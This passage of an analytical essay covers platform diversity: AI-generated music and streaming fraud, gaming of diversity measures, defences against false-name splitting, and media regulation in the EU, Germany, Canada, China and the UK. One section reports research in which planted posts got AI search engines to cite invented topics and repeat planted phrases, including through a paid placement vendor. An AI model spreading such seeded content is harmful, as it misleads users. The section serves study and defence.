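
The gap between supply and listening is much wider in music. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to its October announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). These tracks had first made up more than half of all new tracks by July (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*). They still do on peak days, but they account for only 1% to 3% of plays.

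Most plays of AI-generated tracks may not come from real listeners. Deezer found that up to 85% of them in 2025 were *streaming fraud*, meaning fake plays made to collect royalties. If that rate still holds and these tracks get 2% of all plays, genuine listening to them could be as little as 0.3% of the total. Deezer excludes the fake plays it detects from royalty payments.

Deezer also keeps detected AI tracks out of its recommendations, so its figures don't show how popular they would be otherwise. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), a later announcement, gives some idea of their reach on other services. Of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a separate survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. But one track in a large collection may rarely be played, and Deezer has a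 commercial interest in drawing attention to the problem because it sells its detection technology.

Fake plays affect diversity measures differently from split accounts. In the lower half of this table, 100 artists start with equal shares, and then fraudsters add 10,000 invented artists who together receive 2% of plays.

| Market | Number of names | Effective number (entropy) | Effective number (1/HHI) |
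|---|---|---|---|
| Five producers | 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| After the largest splits into three | 7 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| 100 equal artists | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After 10,000 invented artists join | 10,100 | 121 | 104 |

Adding the invented artists makes a simple count 101 times as large but barely changes the number based on the HHI. The HHI, however, changes most when the largest producer splits. Switching measures to resist one kind of manipulation may therefore leave a platform more exposed to the other.

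### Manipulating AI-search citations

People can also publish material specifically to get AI search engines to cite it. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily ordinary posts get into the answers of ten engines, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Google AI and several Chinese services.

Among 17,211 citations collected in March 2026, the 20 most-cited sites received between 20.5% and 70.8%, depending on the engine. Many of these sites publish work by the public. Of 22 such platforms tested, 15 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting.

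The researchers then posted 27 articles on three topics and asked the engines about them for a week. By the end of the week, eight of the ten engines had cited an article about a concept the researchers had invented. But across all topics and engines, only 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited any of the test articles, and 7.5% repeated a distinctive phrase planted in them.

Competition from other pages probably explains part of the difference. The table includes only answers given on or after the day an engine first cited the researchers' articles on that topic.

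| Topic | Engines that cited the articles | Later answers that cited them | Later answers that repeated a planted phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion on a topic people already discussed | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

Liu and colleagues caution that the topics differed in other ways besides the amount of existing material, and they don't claim that people can reliably manipulate any answer they choose. The risk seems greatest for obscure subjects, where a few posts may be most of what an engine can find.

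Publishing more had diminishing returns. A topic with one article received 24 citations, while a similar topic with 20 articles received 128, only about five times as many. After the researchers deleted their articles on day 11, several engines still cited them over the next four days.

Companies already sell this service. For \$14, a vendor placed 13 posts about another invented topic on five sites within 28 minutes, and one engine cited a post within an hour. This was a single purchase, so it does not show how often such services succeed.

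Liu and colleagues suggested, but did not test, limiting how many citations an engine gives any one site. The limit would help against repeated posts on one site but not against posts spread across five sites. It could also worsen answers to specialist questions that only one good site covers.

### How platforms can flatter their own figures

Platforms decide what to count and usually hold the only complete records, so they can improve their figures without changing anything for independent producers.

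#### Counting in-house suppliers as independent

Some platforms compete with the producers they rank. Patro and colleagues point out that such a platform can use private data and control of its algorithm in ways that rivals can't match and may not detect. They give Amazon's own-brand products as an example. A music service could similarly commission recordings under 50 artist names and report 50 new artists.

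Liu and colleagues measured a related pattern in AI search engines. They compared how often three Chinese engines cited sites belonging to their parent companies with how often other engines cited the same sites. The last column is calculated from the ratios they report.

| Engine | Parent company | Citations to parent's sites | Share the same sites get from other engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin | Baidu | 24.4% | 1.8% |
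| Doubao | ByteDance | 25.9% | 1.9% |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | 14.2% | 2.3% |

The gaps are large but don't prove deliberate favouritism, because an engine may have better access to its parent company's pages than its rivals do. Either way, independent publishers get fewer of the engine's citations.

Counting sites separately can hide concentrated ownership. Suppose an engine gives 24% of its citations to six sites owned by its parent company, 4% each, and divides the rest evenly among 38 independent sites. The effective number of sources is about 40 when counted by site but about 14 when counted by owner.

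#### Choosing the measure or the category

A platform can also choose which accurate figure to publish. When the two smallest of the five producers leave, the Gini coefficient improves but the effective number of producers gets worse, so a platform could report only the Gini coefficient.

A service can also make itself look more diverse by choosing which categories to report and how to define them. Suppose classical music gets 5% of a service's plays and pop gets 95%, with no artist in both. Over a year, the effective number of artists rises from 50 to 100 in classical music and falls from 200 to 150 in pop. The service could announce that diversity in classical music has doubled, although the effective number across the whole service has fallen from about 219 to 166. It could also divide "pop" into four subgenres and report that listeners now hear more genres.

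A platform that checks enough figures will find an apparent improvement in diversity by chance. If it checks 20 independent combinations of measure and category, each with a 5% chance of falsely showing an improvement, the chance that at least one does so is 64%. Choosing the measures before the policy starts would prevent this. Patro and colleagues warn of "fair-washing" when platforms adopt fairness methods without continuing to examine the results.

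### What the defences cost

The two main defences against gaming by producers are to check who owns each account and to group similar content together. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) tested both on the related problem of paying people for data used to train AI. Contributors in their simulations could copy their data or divide it among several accounts. A gain of 1 means the manipulation did not change a contributor's total payment, and a gain of 1.74 means it raised the payment by 74%.

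| Manipulation | No defence | Grouping similar data | Perfect knowledge of ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies under several accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Different data divided among three accounts | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

Grouping worked as well as perfect knowledge against near-copies but did not help when the accounts held different data. The same limit should apply on a platform. If a publisher runs a sports site and a cookery site under different names, comparing their articles will not reveal the common owner.

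#### Checking identity and ownership

The payments in these tests used the Shapley value, which rewards each account for its contribution. Suppose a model works only if it has data from both A and B, so each gets half the reward. If A splits its data between two accounts and the model needs all three accounts, each account gets a third, so A gets two thirds. Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can give every account its exact Shapley value and also make splitting unprofitable in every case.

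The Shapley-based recommender of Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz has a similar weakness. It picks at random among items that satisfy a user well enough. If two creators each have one equally good item, each gets half the views, but a creator who adds a copy of their own item gets two thirds.

Identity checks could stop this if they reveal who controls each account, but they would burden small producers more than large companies, which have lawyers and can set up subsidiaries. Some writers also need to be anonymous for their safety. A platform could let them publish under pseudonyms while verifying them privately, but they would have to trust the platform with their names.

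A fee for each account is simpler but can be worse for newcomers. In the Shapley example, with $n$ contributors whose data are all necessary, a second account adds

$$\frac{n-1}{n(n+1)}$$

of the total reward. With 100 contributors, an honest one earns 1% and a second account adds 0.98%. The platform can't tell first accounts from extra ones, so a fee high enough to deter splitting would take almost everything an honest contributor earns. The fee could be lower if an extra account were less valuable.

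#### Grouping near-duplicates

Grouping can mistakenly treat copies as separate (a *false split*) or independent work as copies (a *false merge*). When Burnat and Davidson shared each group's payment equally among its accounts, false merges raised the gain from manipulation to 2.46, which was worse than having no defence. False splits alone raised it to only 1.13.

The difference arises because accounts grouped together share equally. If the system wrongly groups an honest contributor with a manipulator, the manipulator gets half with one account but three quarters with three. Sharing by the amount of distinct data instead of the number of accounts cut the effect of these false merges by more than half, but it requires a reliable way to decide who owns each piece of data.

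The best similarity threshold also depends on the type of content. In tests with images, a strict threshold stopped the manipulation. With news text, a strict threshold let near-copies through and left a gain of 1.78, while a looser one reduced the gain to 1.00. A platform would therefore need to test thresholds separately for each type of content.

These results concern payments for data, but wrongly merging separate producers would be a serious risk in feeds too. A platform might group two folk musicians who play the same traditional song, or an original video with a stranger's copy of it. If the group shares one allowance of exposure, the original creator loses audience to the copyist. Reliable records of who published first would help, but a copyist may post on a platform before the original creator does.

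#### Setting a minimum standard

A minimum standard can remove material that has no real audience. In July 2026, Deezer announced that it would delete fully AI-generated tracks that were linked to fake plays or that nobody had played for at least six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. Applying the six-month rule to all music would also delete songs by unknown musicians, including some a diversity policy is meant to help.

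Detection errors matter at this scale. Deezer says it filters 99.9% of AI-made music, according to RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026). At 90,000 AI-made tracks a day, about 90 would still get through. How often the tool flags human work by mistake matters more to musicians. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 90,000 human-made tracks a day, 900 would lose their place in recommendations daily.

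Patro and colleagues suggest giving weight to features that are hard to copy, such as a video's views or a product's reviews. This makes a new duplicate less valuable, but it also disadvantages honest newcomers, who have no views or reviews yet, and gives manipulators a reason to buy fake ones.

#### Keeping measures secret or changing them

Producers find it harder to exploit a rule they don't know. Patro and colleagues note that European Commission guidelines let platforms withhold ranking details that would help people manipulate results. But secrecy also makes it harder for producers to challenge unfair treatment, and for outsiders to notice when a platform has chosen a measure that makes it look good.

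As a compromise, a platform could publish ten measures in advance and let an outside body pick three at random for each report. Everyone would know the possible measures, but neither producers nor the platform could concentrate on one. However, reports would be harder to compare from year to year unless the platform calculated all ten measures every time and stored the results with the outside body.

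#### Outside audits

Outsiders can check some claims without a platform's help. Liu and colleagues needed only 120 questions per engine to find the high rates of citations to parent companies' sites. Anyone could repeat such a test every few months, although the engine's answers may vary and the results depend on the questions.

False independence is harder to audit from outside. A cited page doesn't show who paid for it, and warning signs such as sudden changes of topic or near-identical posts on several sites also occur in ordinary marketing. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend treating these signs as reasons to investigate, not as proof.

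An auditor with access to a platform's records could draw a random sample of supposedly independent producers, trace who owns and pays them, and recalculate the effective number by owner. The auditor could also add up the exposure of every supplier that the platform owns or commissions. This requires payment records and personal data, so the auditor would need strict confidentiality rules. A platform that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick one who is unlikely to look closely.

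## Should protecting diversity be required, and who should decide what counts?

Before an auditor can check whether a platform has met a diversity target, someone has to decide that there should be one and what it should measure. Several governments have passed rules meant to protect diversity in news, films and music. Most require companies to report on risks or treat producers fairly, and hardly any specify how attention should be spread.

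### The case for a requirement

Mistakes about producers are hard to undo because when a specialist publisher closes, its staff take other jobs and its readers form other habits. Suppose that supporting the publisher reduces users' benefit by 1 unit a year, and there is a 20% chance that from next year its work will be worth 10 units a year to them. A platform could support it for one year and continue only if the work proves valuable. Users would lose 1 unit in the first year and have a 20% chance of gaining a net 9 units a year afterwards, or 1.8 a year on average. The argument for support is much weaker if a similar publisher would soon replace the one that closed.

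Letting users decide doesn't solve this problem, because they can choose only from what still exists, as user 6 does in the six-user example.

Some benefits also reach people who never use the product. If a local newspaper exposes corruption on the town council, every resident gains, but engagement data cover only its readers. In IMS's *Digital Services Act Risk Assessment feedback*, a group of civil-society organisations argues that having many journalistic sources is itself a defence against disinformation. EU law already recognises this kind of interest. Ledger (2026) explains in *Reform of AVMSD* that, under Article 3 of the European Media Freedom Act, citizens should have access to a plurality of editorially independent media. This civic argument is strong for news but much weaker for comedy clips or phone cases.

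### The case against

Someone who watches football every night may just like football. A platform that shows them something else for the good of society replaces their judgment with its own or a regulator's. A diversity requirement may also be unnecessary where better matching already spreads attention, as it did in the Netflix experiment, although the least-watched titles there gained almost nothing.

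On this view, producers have a right to publish but no right to an audience. Places in a feed are limited, so guaranteeing one producer a place takes it from another who may have done more to earn it.

The power to define diversity can also be abused, because there is no agreed standard for how much diversity is enough. Bengani and colleagues describe an audit in which eleven outlets supplied 86% of the articles on Google News in Germany over six days. In another, three sources supplied over 45% of the stories that Apple News's algorithm chose as "trending", compared with 24% of those that its human editors chose as "top stories". They write that anyone unhappy with such figures should say what they ought to be, and that researchers have not agreed on an answer. An official who could punish a company for "too little" diversity would therefore have wide discretion, and could use it to help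 friendly outlets.

European law also limits what platforms can be required to do, because such duties restrict the freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. Ledger therefore argues that stricter rules should apply only to platforms that many people use to reach media.

### A narrower goal

Boutilier and colleagues, and Huang, propose systems that maximize the long-term benefit to *users*. A rule requiring only this would protect producers whom users would miss, and nobody would have to decide how many producers or viewpoints are enough.

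It would not protect everything that supporters of diversity care about. It would not count residents who benefit from a newspaper they don't read, and a producer with a very small audience could still lose its place.

Compliance would also be hard to check, since a company could defend almost any ranking with its own forecast of long-term benefit. A regulator could instead require the largest platforms to run tests that can detect the loss of producers, such as multi-year comparisons between countries, and publish the results.

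### What existing rules require

The main rules differ in whom they cover and who checks them.

| Rule | Who must act | Main duty | How authorities check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with over 45 million monthly users | Assess and reduce risks, including risks to media pluralism | Yearly reports, supervised by the European Commission and national regulators |
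| European Media Freedom Act, Article 18 | Very large platforms | Warn recognized media before removing their content | Mainly after complaints from media companies |
| Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, § 94 | Services that pass on other people's content, such as YouTube | Do not discriminate against journalism | After a complaint by the affected outlet, or in obvious cases |
| EU audiovisual directive | On-demand video services | Keep a minimum share of European works | National regulators |
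| Canada's Online Streaming Act | Streaming services | Promote and recommend Canadian programmes | Commitments by each service, not yet set |
| China's campaign of 2024–25 | Online platforms | Deal with filter bubbles and other problems with algorithms | A three-month government campaign |

#### Risk reports without measurements

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large platforms to assess the risks from their services, including their algorithms, at least once a year. These risks include harm to "the freedom and pluralism of the media", according to the text of the law in Prighter's *Article 34*. Platforms must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. According to PPC Land's *Systemic risk*, these measures can include testing and adapting recommender systems.

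This is the broadest of the six rules. In principle it covers the whole problem of feeds that deprive small outlets of an audience, but so far it has produced little information about that problem. *From first to second iteration* (2026), a review by the civil-society organisations Liberties and EPD, examined the reports that companies including Meta, Google, TikTok and X published in November 2025. The companies wrote mostly about disinformation and "bad actors", especially around elections, and gave pluralism little or no attention. They published no measures of how diverse people's exposure was and no baseline figures, so outsiders can't tell whether any change to a recommender helped.

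Platforms' risk ratings are hard to compare. Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, found that Snapchat rated the severity of risks on three levels, Pinterest on four and TikTok on five, while Google used no scale. The EU's board of national regulators must identify best practices in a yearly overview, but its first one listed what companies do without judging whether it works. According to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*, the Commission considers the platforms' handling of risks generally effective, but there are no published exposure figures to support that view for diversity.

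The Commission could fix part of this without a new law, because it can already issue guidelines on reducing particular risks. It could ask each platform for the effective number of news outlets in its users' feeds, counted by owner. AlgorithmWatch's *Making sense of the Digital Services Act* (2023) outlined a method for assessing risks to media freedom and diversity. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* traces companies' focus on disinformation to years of research and discussion among experts rather than to the law alone, so similar work on pluralism might change what companies report.

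#### Protection from unfair treatment

The European Media Freedom Act has applied since August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA)* (2026), a very large platform that intends to remove a media provider's content must notify the provider, explain why and allow 24 hours for a reply. To qualify for this protection, Ledger writes, outlets must disclose who owns them, be editorially independent, accept regulation or self-regulation, and not publish AI-generated content without human review. Digital Watch's *EMFA guidance sets expectations for Big Tech media protections* reports that the European Broadcasting Union, which represents public broadcasters, complains that major platforms are delaying compliance.

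Full compliance with Article 18 would not bring any outlet new readers, because the article only protects outlets against removal. A small newspaper's usual problem is that the algorithm never recommends it.

Germany's rule addresses ranking more directly. Under the MStV's *§ 94 Diskriminierungsfreiheit*, a service with especially strong influence over the visibility of journalism may not systematically depart from its published ranking criteria without good reason. The criteria also must not unfairly and systematically hinder any outlet.

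Suppose a platform announces that it ranks news by predicted clicks, applies this to everyone, and ends up giving ten national outlets 90% of the exposure. The platform has followed its own criteria, so a local newspaper would have to show that ranking by clicks is unfair to it, which is much harder than showing that it has few readers. The outlet normally also has to bring the complaint itself, without seeing the platform's data. In its *Forderungskatalog Medienintermediäre* (2024), the media regulator of North Rhine-Westphalia asked for powers to investigate on its own initiative and for platforms to be required to help establish the facts.

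The German states have agreed on a draft treaty that would link § 94 to the European protection against removal and allow fines of up to €1.5 million for breaking the European rule. They plan to sign it by January 2027, according to the Senat von Berlin's *Neunter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026). Chatbots are another gap. *Handlungsempfehlungen GVK Gutachten 2026* (2026), a set of recommendations from Germany's media authorities (Die medienanstalten), raises the question of whether services such as ChatGPT and Gemini should have non-discrimination and transparency duties, and suggests considering a separate legal category for AI-generated content.

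#### Quotas and prominence

The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive requires on-demand services such as Netflix to make European works at least 30% of their catalogues and to give them prominence. The percentage is easy to check, but it applies to what a service offers, not to what people watch. If 300 of a service's 1,000 titles are European, and they average a fifth as many views as the other titles, the service meets the quota but European works get only about 8% of views. The service would also meet the quota if a single studio had made all 300.

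The directive separately allows countries to require prominence for media "of general interest", such as public broadcasters. In Advanced Television's *EBU*, the broadcasters argue that few countries have done so because the rule is optional, and they want it to be mandatory. The SAA, which represents screenwriters and directors, wants a higher quota and mandatory prominence for European works. Newspaper publishers warn in News Media Europe's *Audiovisual Prominence Rules and the Threat to the Written Word* (2026) that prominence for video would push written news down on platforms that carry both. A rule meant to protect one kind of producer can reduce the exposure of another with an equally good claim.

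The Commission must evaluate the directive by December 19, 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. In July, the EU's media regulators called for a revised directive that would keep protecting pluralism and cultural diversity (European Media Board, *The Media Board presents its suggestions for a revision of the AVMSD*, 2026).

#### Canada's slow start

Canada's law goes further than Europe's quota because it applies to recommendations. Under the Online Streaming Act of 2023, streaming services "shall clearly promote and recommend Canadian programming". The broadcasting regulator, the CRTC (2026), said in May 2026 that, under this rule, Canadian and Indigenous works should be visible even to people who aren't looking for them, and should appear in general recommendations as well as in special Canadian sections.

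The CRTC set no industry-wide targets because, it said, there is no accepted way to measure visibility and services often can't tell which titles officially count as Canadian. Each service will make its own commitments, measure a starting point and report its progress, with a first general review after three years of reporting. This is slow, but it would produce the baseline figures that the European risk reports lack. In late August, a Canadian Press article carried by CJME reported that streamers did not yet have specific discoverability rules to follow.

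Foreign streamers told the CRTC that they already make Canadian works easy to find, and that any rules should suit each service. The United States treats the law as a trade barrier, and the dispute contributed to the collapse of its trade talks with Canada in August. *Big tech sent a wish list to U.S. trade negotiators* (Collins, 2026) reports that an industry group representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple raised objections to the rules with US negotiators in November. A small country that sets a target for foreign platforms may therefore harm its own unrelated industries.

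Canada's goal is also narrower than diversity of producers. A service could triple the Canadian share of its recommendations by promoting one hit series.

#### China's campaign

In November 2024, Chinese government and Communist Party agencies began a three-month campaign against problems with algorithms, including filter bubbles, in which people see only content that matches their views. TechNode reports that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, later opened a website explaining how its recommendation models work. A vice-president of the company denied that its algorithms contribute to filter bubbles.

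The campaign shows that a government can get a large platform to disclose more within months, but disclosure doesn't show that anyone's feed became more varied. China also censors political speech, so a Douyin feed can offer more variety only within the limits the state allows. The same people decide whether a feed is too narrow and which opinions may never appear in it, which is the abuse that opponents of diversity rules fear.

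There is little evidence that any of these six rules has spread attention more evenly. Most don't require companies to measure exposure before and after a change, so there may be no way to show whether they worked.

### Remedies that leave the ranking goal alone

#### Equal treatment in search

Competition law can stop a platform from abusing its position without requiring it to value diversity. For example, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority imposed its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) on Google on June 17. Google must rank unpaid search results, including those in AI answers, by objective and non-discriminatory criteria such as relevance and quality. It must apply the same criteria to its own content as to other people's and must not reward sites for buying advertisements. It must also give notice of major changes and handle complaints about them.

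Google had six months to comply, so the requirement takes full effect in mid-December 2026. New search features are exempt from the equal-treatment rule for up to six months. Some respondents wanted the CMA to tie "objective" to standards that outsiders could verify, but the CMA decided the word was clear enough. The rule should help a travel site that loses its place to Google's own travel product, but it does nothing for a site that loses to a larger rival under criteria that treat both alike.

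Publishers have had less success in the United States. A federal judge dismissed antitrust claims that the education company Chegg and Penske Media brought over Google's AI search, and rejected a proposed class action by Arkansas newspapers, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

#### Opting out of AI answers

Another British rule, the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), requires Google to let publishers control the use of their search content in generative AI. The rule, imposed on June 3, also requires Google to credit sources clearly and give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with their content in AI features. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today* reports that controls for single pages will take nine months.

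Publishers might previously have feared that they would lose their place in ordinary search if they opted out of AI answers. The fair-ranking rule addresses this fear by barring Google from penalizing sites for opting out.

The value of opting out of AI answers depends on whether other publishers have the same reporting. If ten newspapers report the same election result and one opts out, the engine writes its answer from the other nine, so the newspaper loses its citation and gains almost no readers. If all ten opted out, the engine would have to send readers to them, pay them or leave out their reporting. A publisher with reporting that nobody else has can get the same bargaining power alone, so opting out suits specialists better than general newspapers. Opting out also removes sources from AI answers, so it can help producers survive while making the answers less diverse.

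#### Payment

Licensing replaces some of the income that publishers lose when readers stop visiting their sites. Google says about 400 publishers have joined its News AI licensing pilot. Abu-Fadel names *The Washington Post*, CNN, Axios and the *Financial Times* as participants, all of which are large organisations. If a company pays mainly the publishers that could sue it or whose absence users would notice, small publishers fall further behind.

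The formula for dividing the money also matters. Suppose five publishers receive 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5% of citations and share \$100. If the company pays by citation, the two smallest get \$5 each. If it divides half of the money equally and the other half by citations, the two smallest get \$12.50 each and the largest gets \$40. But the equal half would reward publishers for splitting themselves into several names.

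Compulsory payment carries a different risk, which is that platforms may block news instead of paying for it. Canada's Online News Act of 2023 requires large platforms to bargain with news publishers, and Meta responded by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada.

Governments can also pay for producers through a general fund. The CRTC plans one for channels of "exceptional importance", including those that serve Indigenous people and linguistic minorities. Broadcasting groups, including streaming companies, would contribute 1.55% of their audiovisual revenue if they have at least C\$100 million in Canadian revenue. A fund can keep a channel going whatever the algorithm does, but someone has to collect the money. The CRTC has also told streamers to raise their spending on Canadian content from 5% to 15% of their Canadian revenue. The CRTC had collected nothing by May 2026, according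 to CP24's *CRTC says streamers must pay three times as much for Canadian content* (2026). Legree (2026) reports in *‘Nothing further to report’* that the government still planned in September to drop payment requirements for streamers.

#### More control for users

Users could also decide how varied their feeds should be. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The European Media Freedom Act gives people a right to customize the media offering on devices such as smart televisions.

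A platform could let people choose a ranking made by someone else, such as a newspaper, a university or a group of fans, as the social network Bluesky already does. This respects users' choices and prevents any single company or ministry from defining diversity for everyone. Third-party rankers need access to data. The CMA now requires Google to let users transfer their search data to authorized services, although the uses it mentions are ones such as shopping deals and travel suggestions.

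User controls barely change small producers' total exposure if few people use them. Suppose small producers get 10% of exposure in the standard feed and 30% in a diverse one. If 5% of users switch, small producers' overall share rises to only 11%. User controls are a good solution for people who find their feeds too narrow, but they can't keep a producer in business who needs many more viewers than the people who switch can provide.

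### Which remedy for which harm?

Much of the dispute over a diversity requirement mixes up problems that need different solutions.

| Harm | Best-suited remedy | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A platform favours its own products or its advertisers | Equal-treatment rules | Fair competition can still end in concentration |
| AI answers use publishers' work without sending readers | Opt-outs and licensing | Small publishers have little bargaining power |
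| Ranking drives out producers whom users would miss | A long-term goal that accounts for supply | Outsiders must trust or test the company's forecasts |
| Important journalism can't pay for itself | Direct funding | Funding doesn't bring an audience |
| A user wants a more varied feed | User controls and third-party ranking | Most of the feed's other users may keep the default |
| Citizens rarely see important opposing views | A public target for exposure | People disagree about which views are important |

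Only the third and last rows require changing what the algorithm optimizes for. A mistake or abuse would do the most damage in the last row, so it needs the strongest justification.

### Who could set the target?

Companies have the data and can correct a bad rule quickly, but they benefit from a definition of diversity they already meet. Producers know what they need to survive, but each group tends to ask for a rule that favours its own members, as in the dispute between broadcasters and newspaper publishers. Individual users can speak for their own feeds, but not for other people who depend on producers those users never watch.

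That leaves public bodies to decide what counts. Ledger calls the choice of which media deserve protection "ultimately a political decision", which suggests that elected legislators should make it publicly. Regulators can gather evidence, but the people they hear from are rarely typical of the public. The CRTC received 135 submissions and heard 66 parties, mostly companies, industry groups and other organisations, with some individuals.

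A citizens' panel could fill part of this gap. Its members, chosen at random from the public, would hear from platforms, producers and researchers before making a recommendation. A panel would suit a question of values, such as whether a public broadcaster's news app should show views in proportion to their support or give each equal space. It would be less suited to technical questions, such as whether to use the HHI or the Gini coefficient. The organizers could also sway the result by choosing which experts speak, so they should let opposing sides pick some of them.

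Several groups could share these decisions. Legislators could set the purpose and its limits, an independent regulator could choose and publish the measures, and companies could decide how to meet them. Canada's law already sets one such limit by forbidding the CRTC to require a specific algorithm. Ledger proposes a similar division within Europe, in which each country would choose the media that deserve prominence and the regulator in the platform's home country would enforce the rules.

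A regulator can count owners and outlets without reading what they publish, so a target for producer diversity gives it little power over opinion. A target for viewpoint diversity, however, requires someone to decide which views exist and how much space each deserves. The state should not make that decision for privately run feeds. News organisations can make it for their own apps, and users can make it by choosing among rankings. Any target for producers should expire after a few years unless legislators renew it, because different producers will need help by then.
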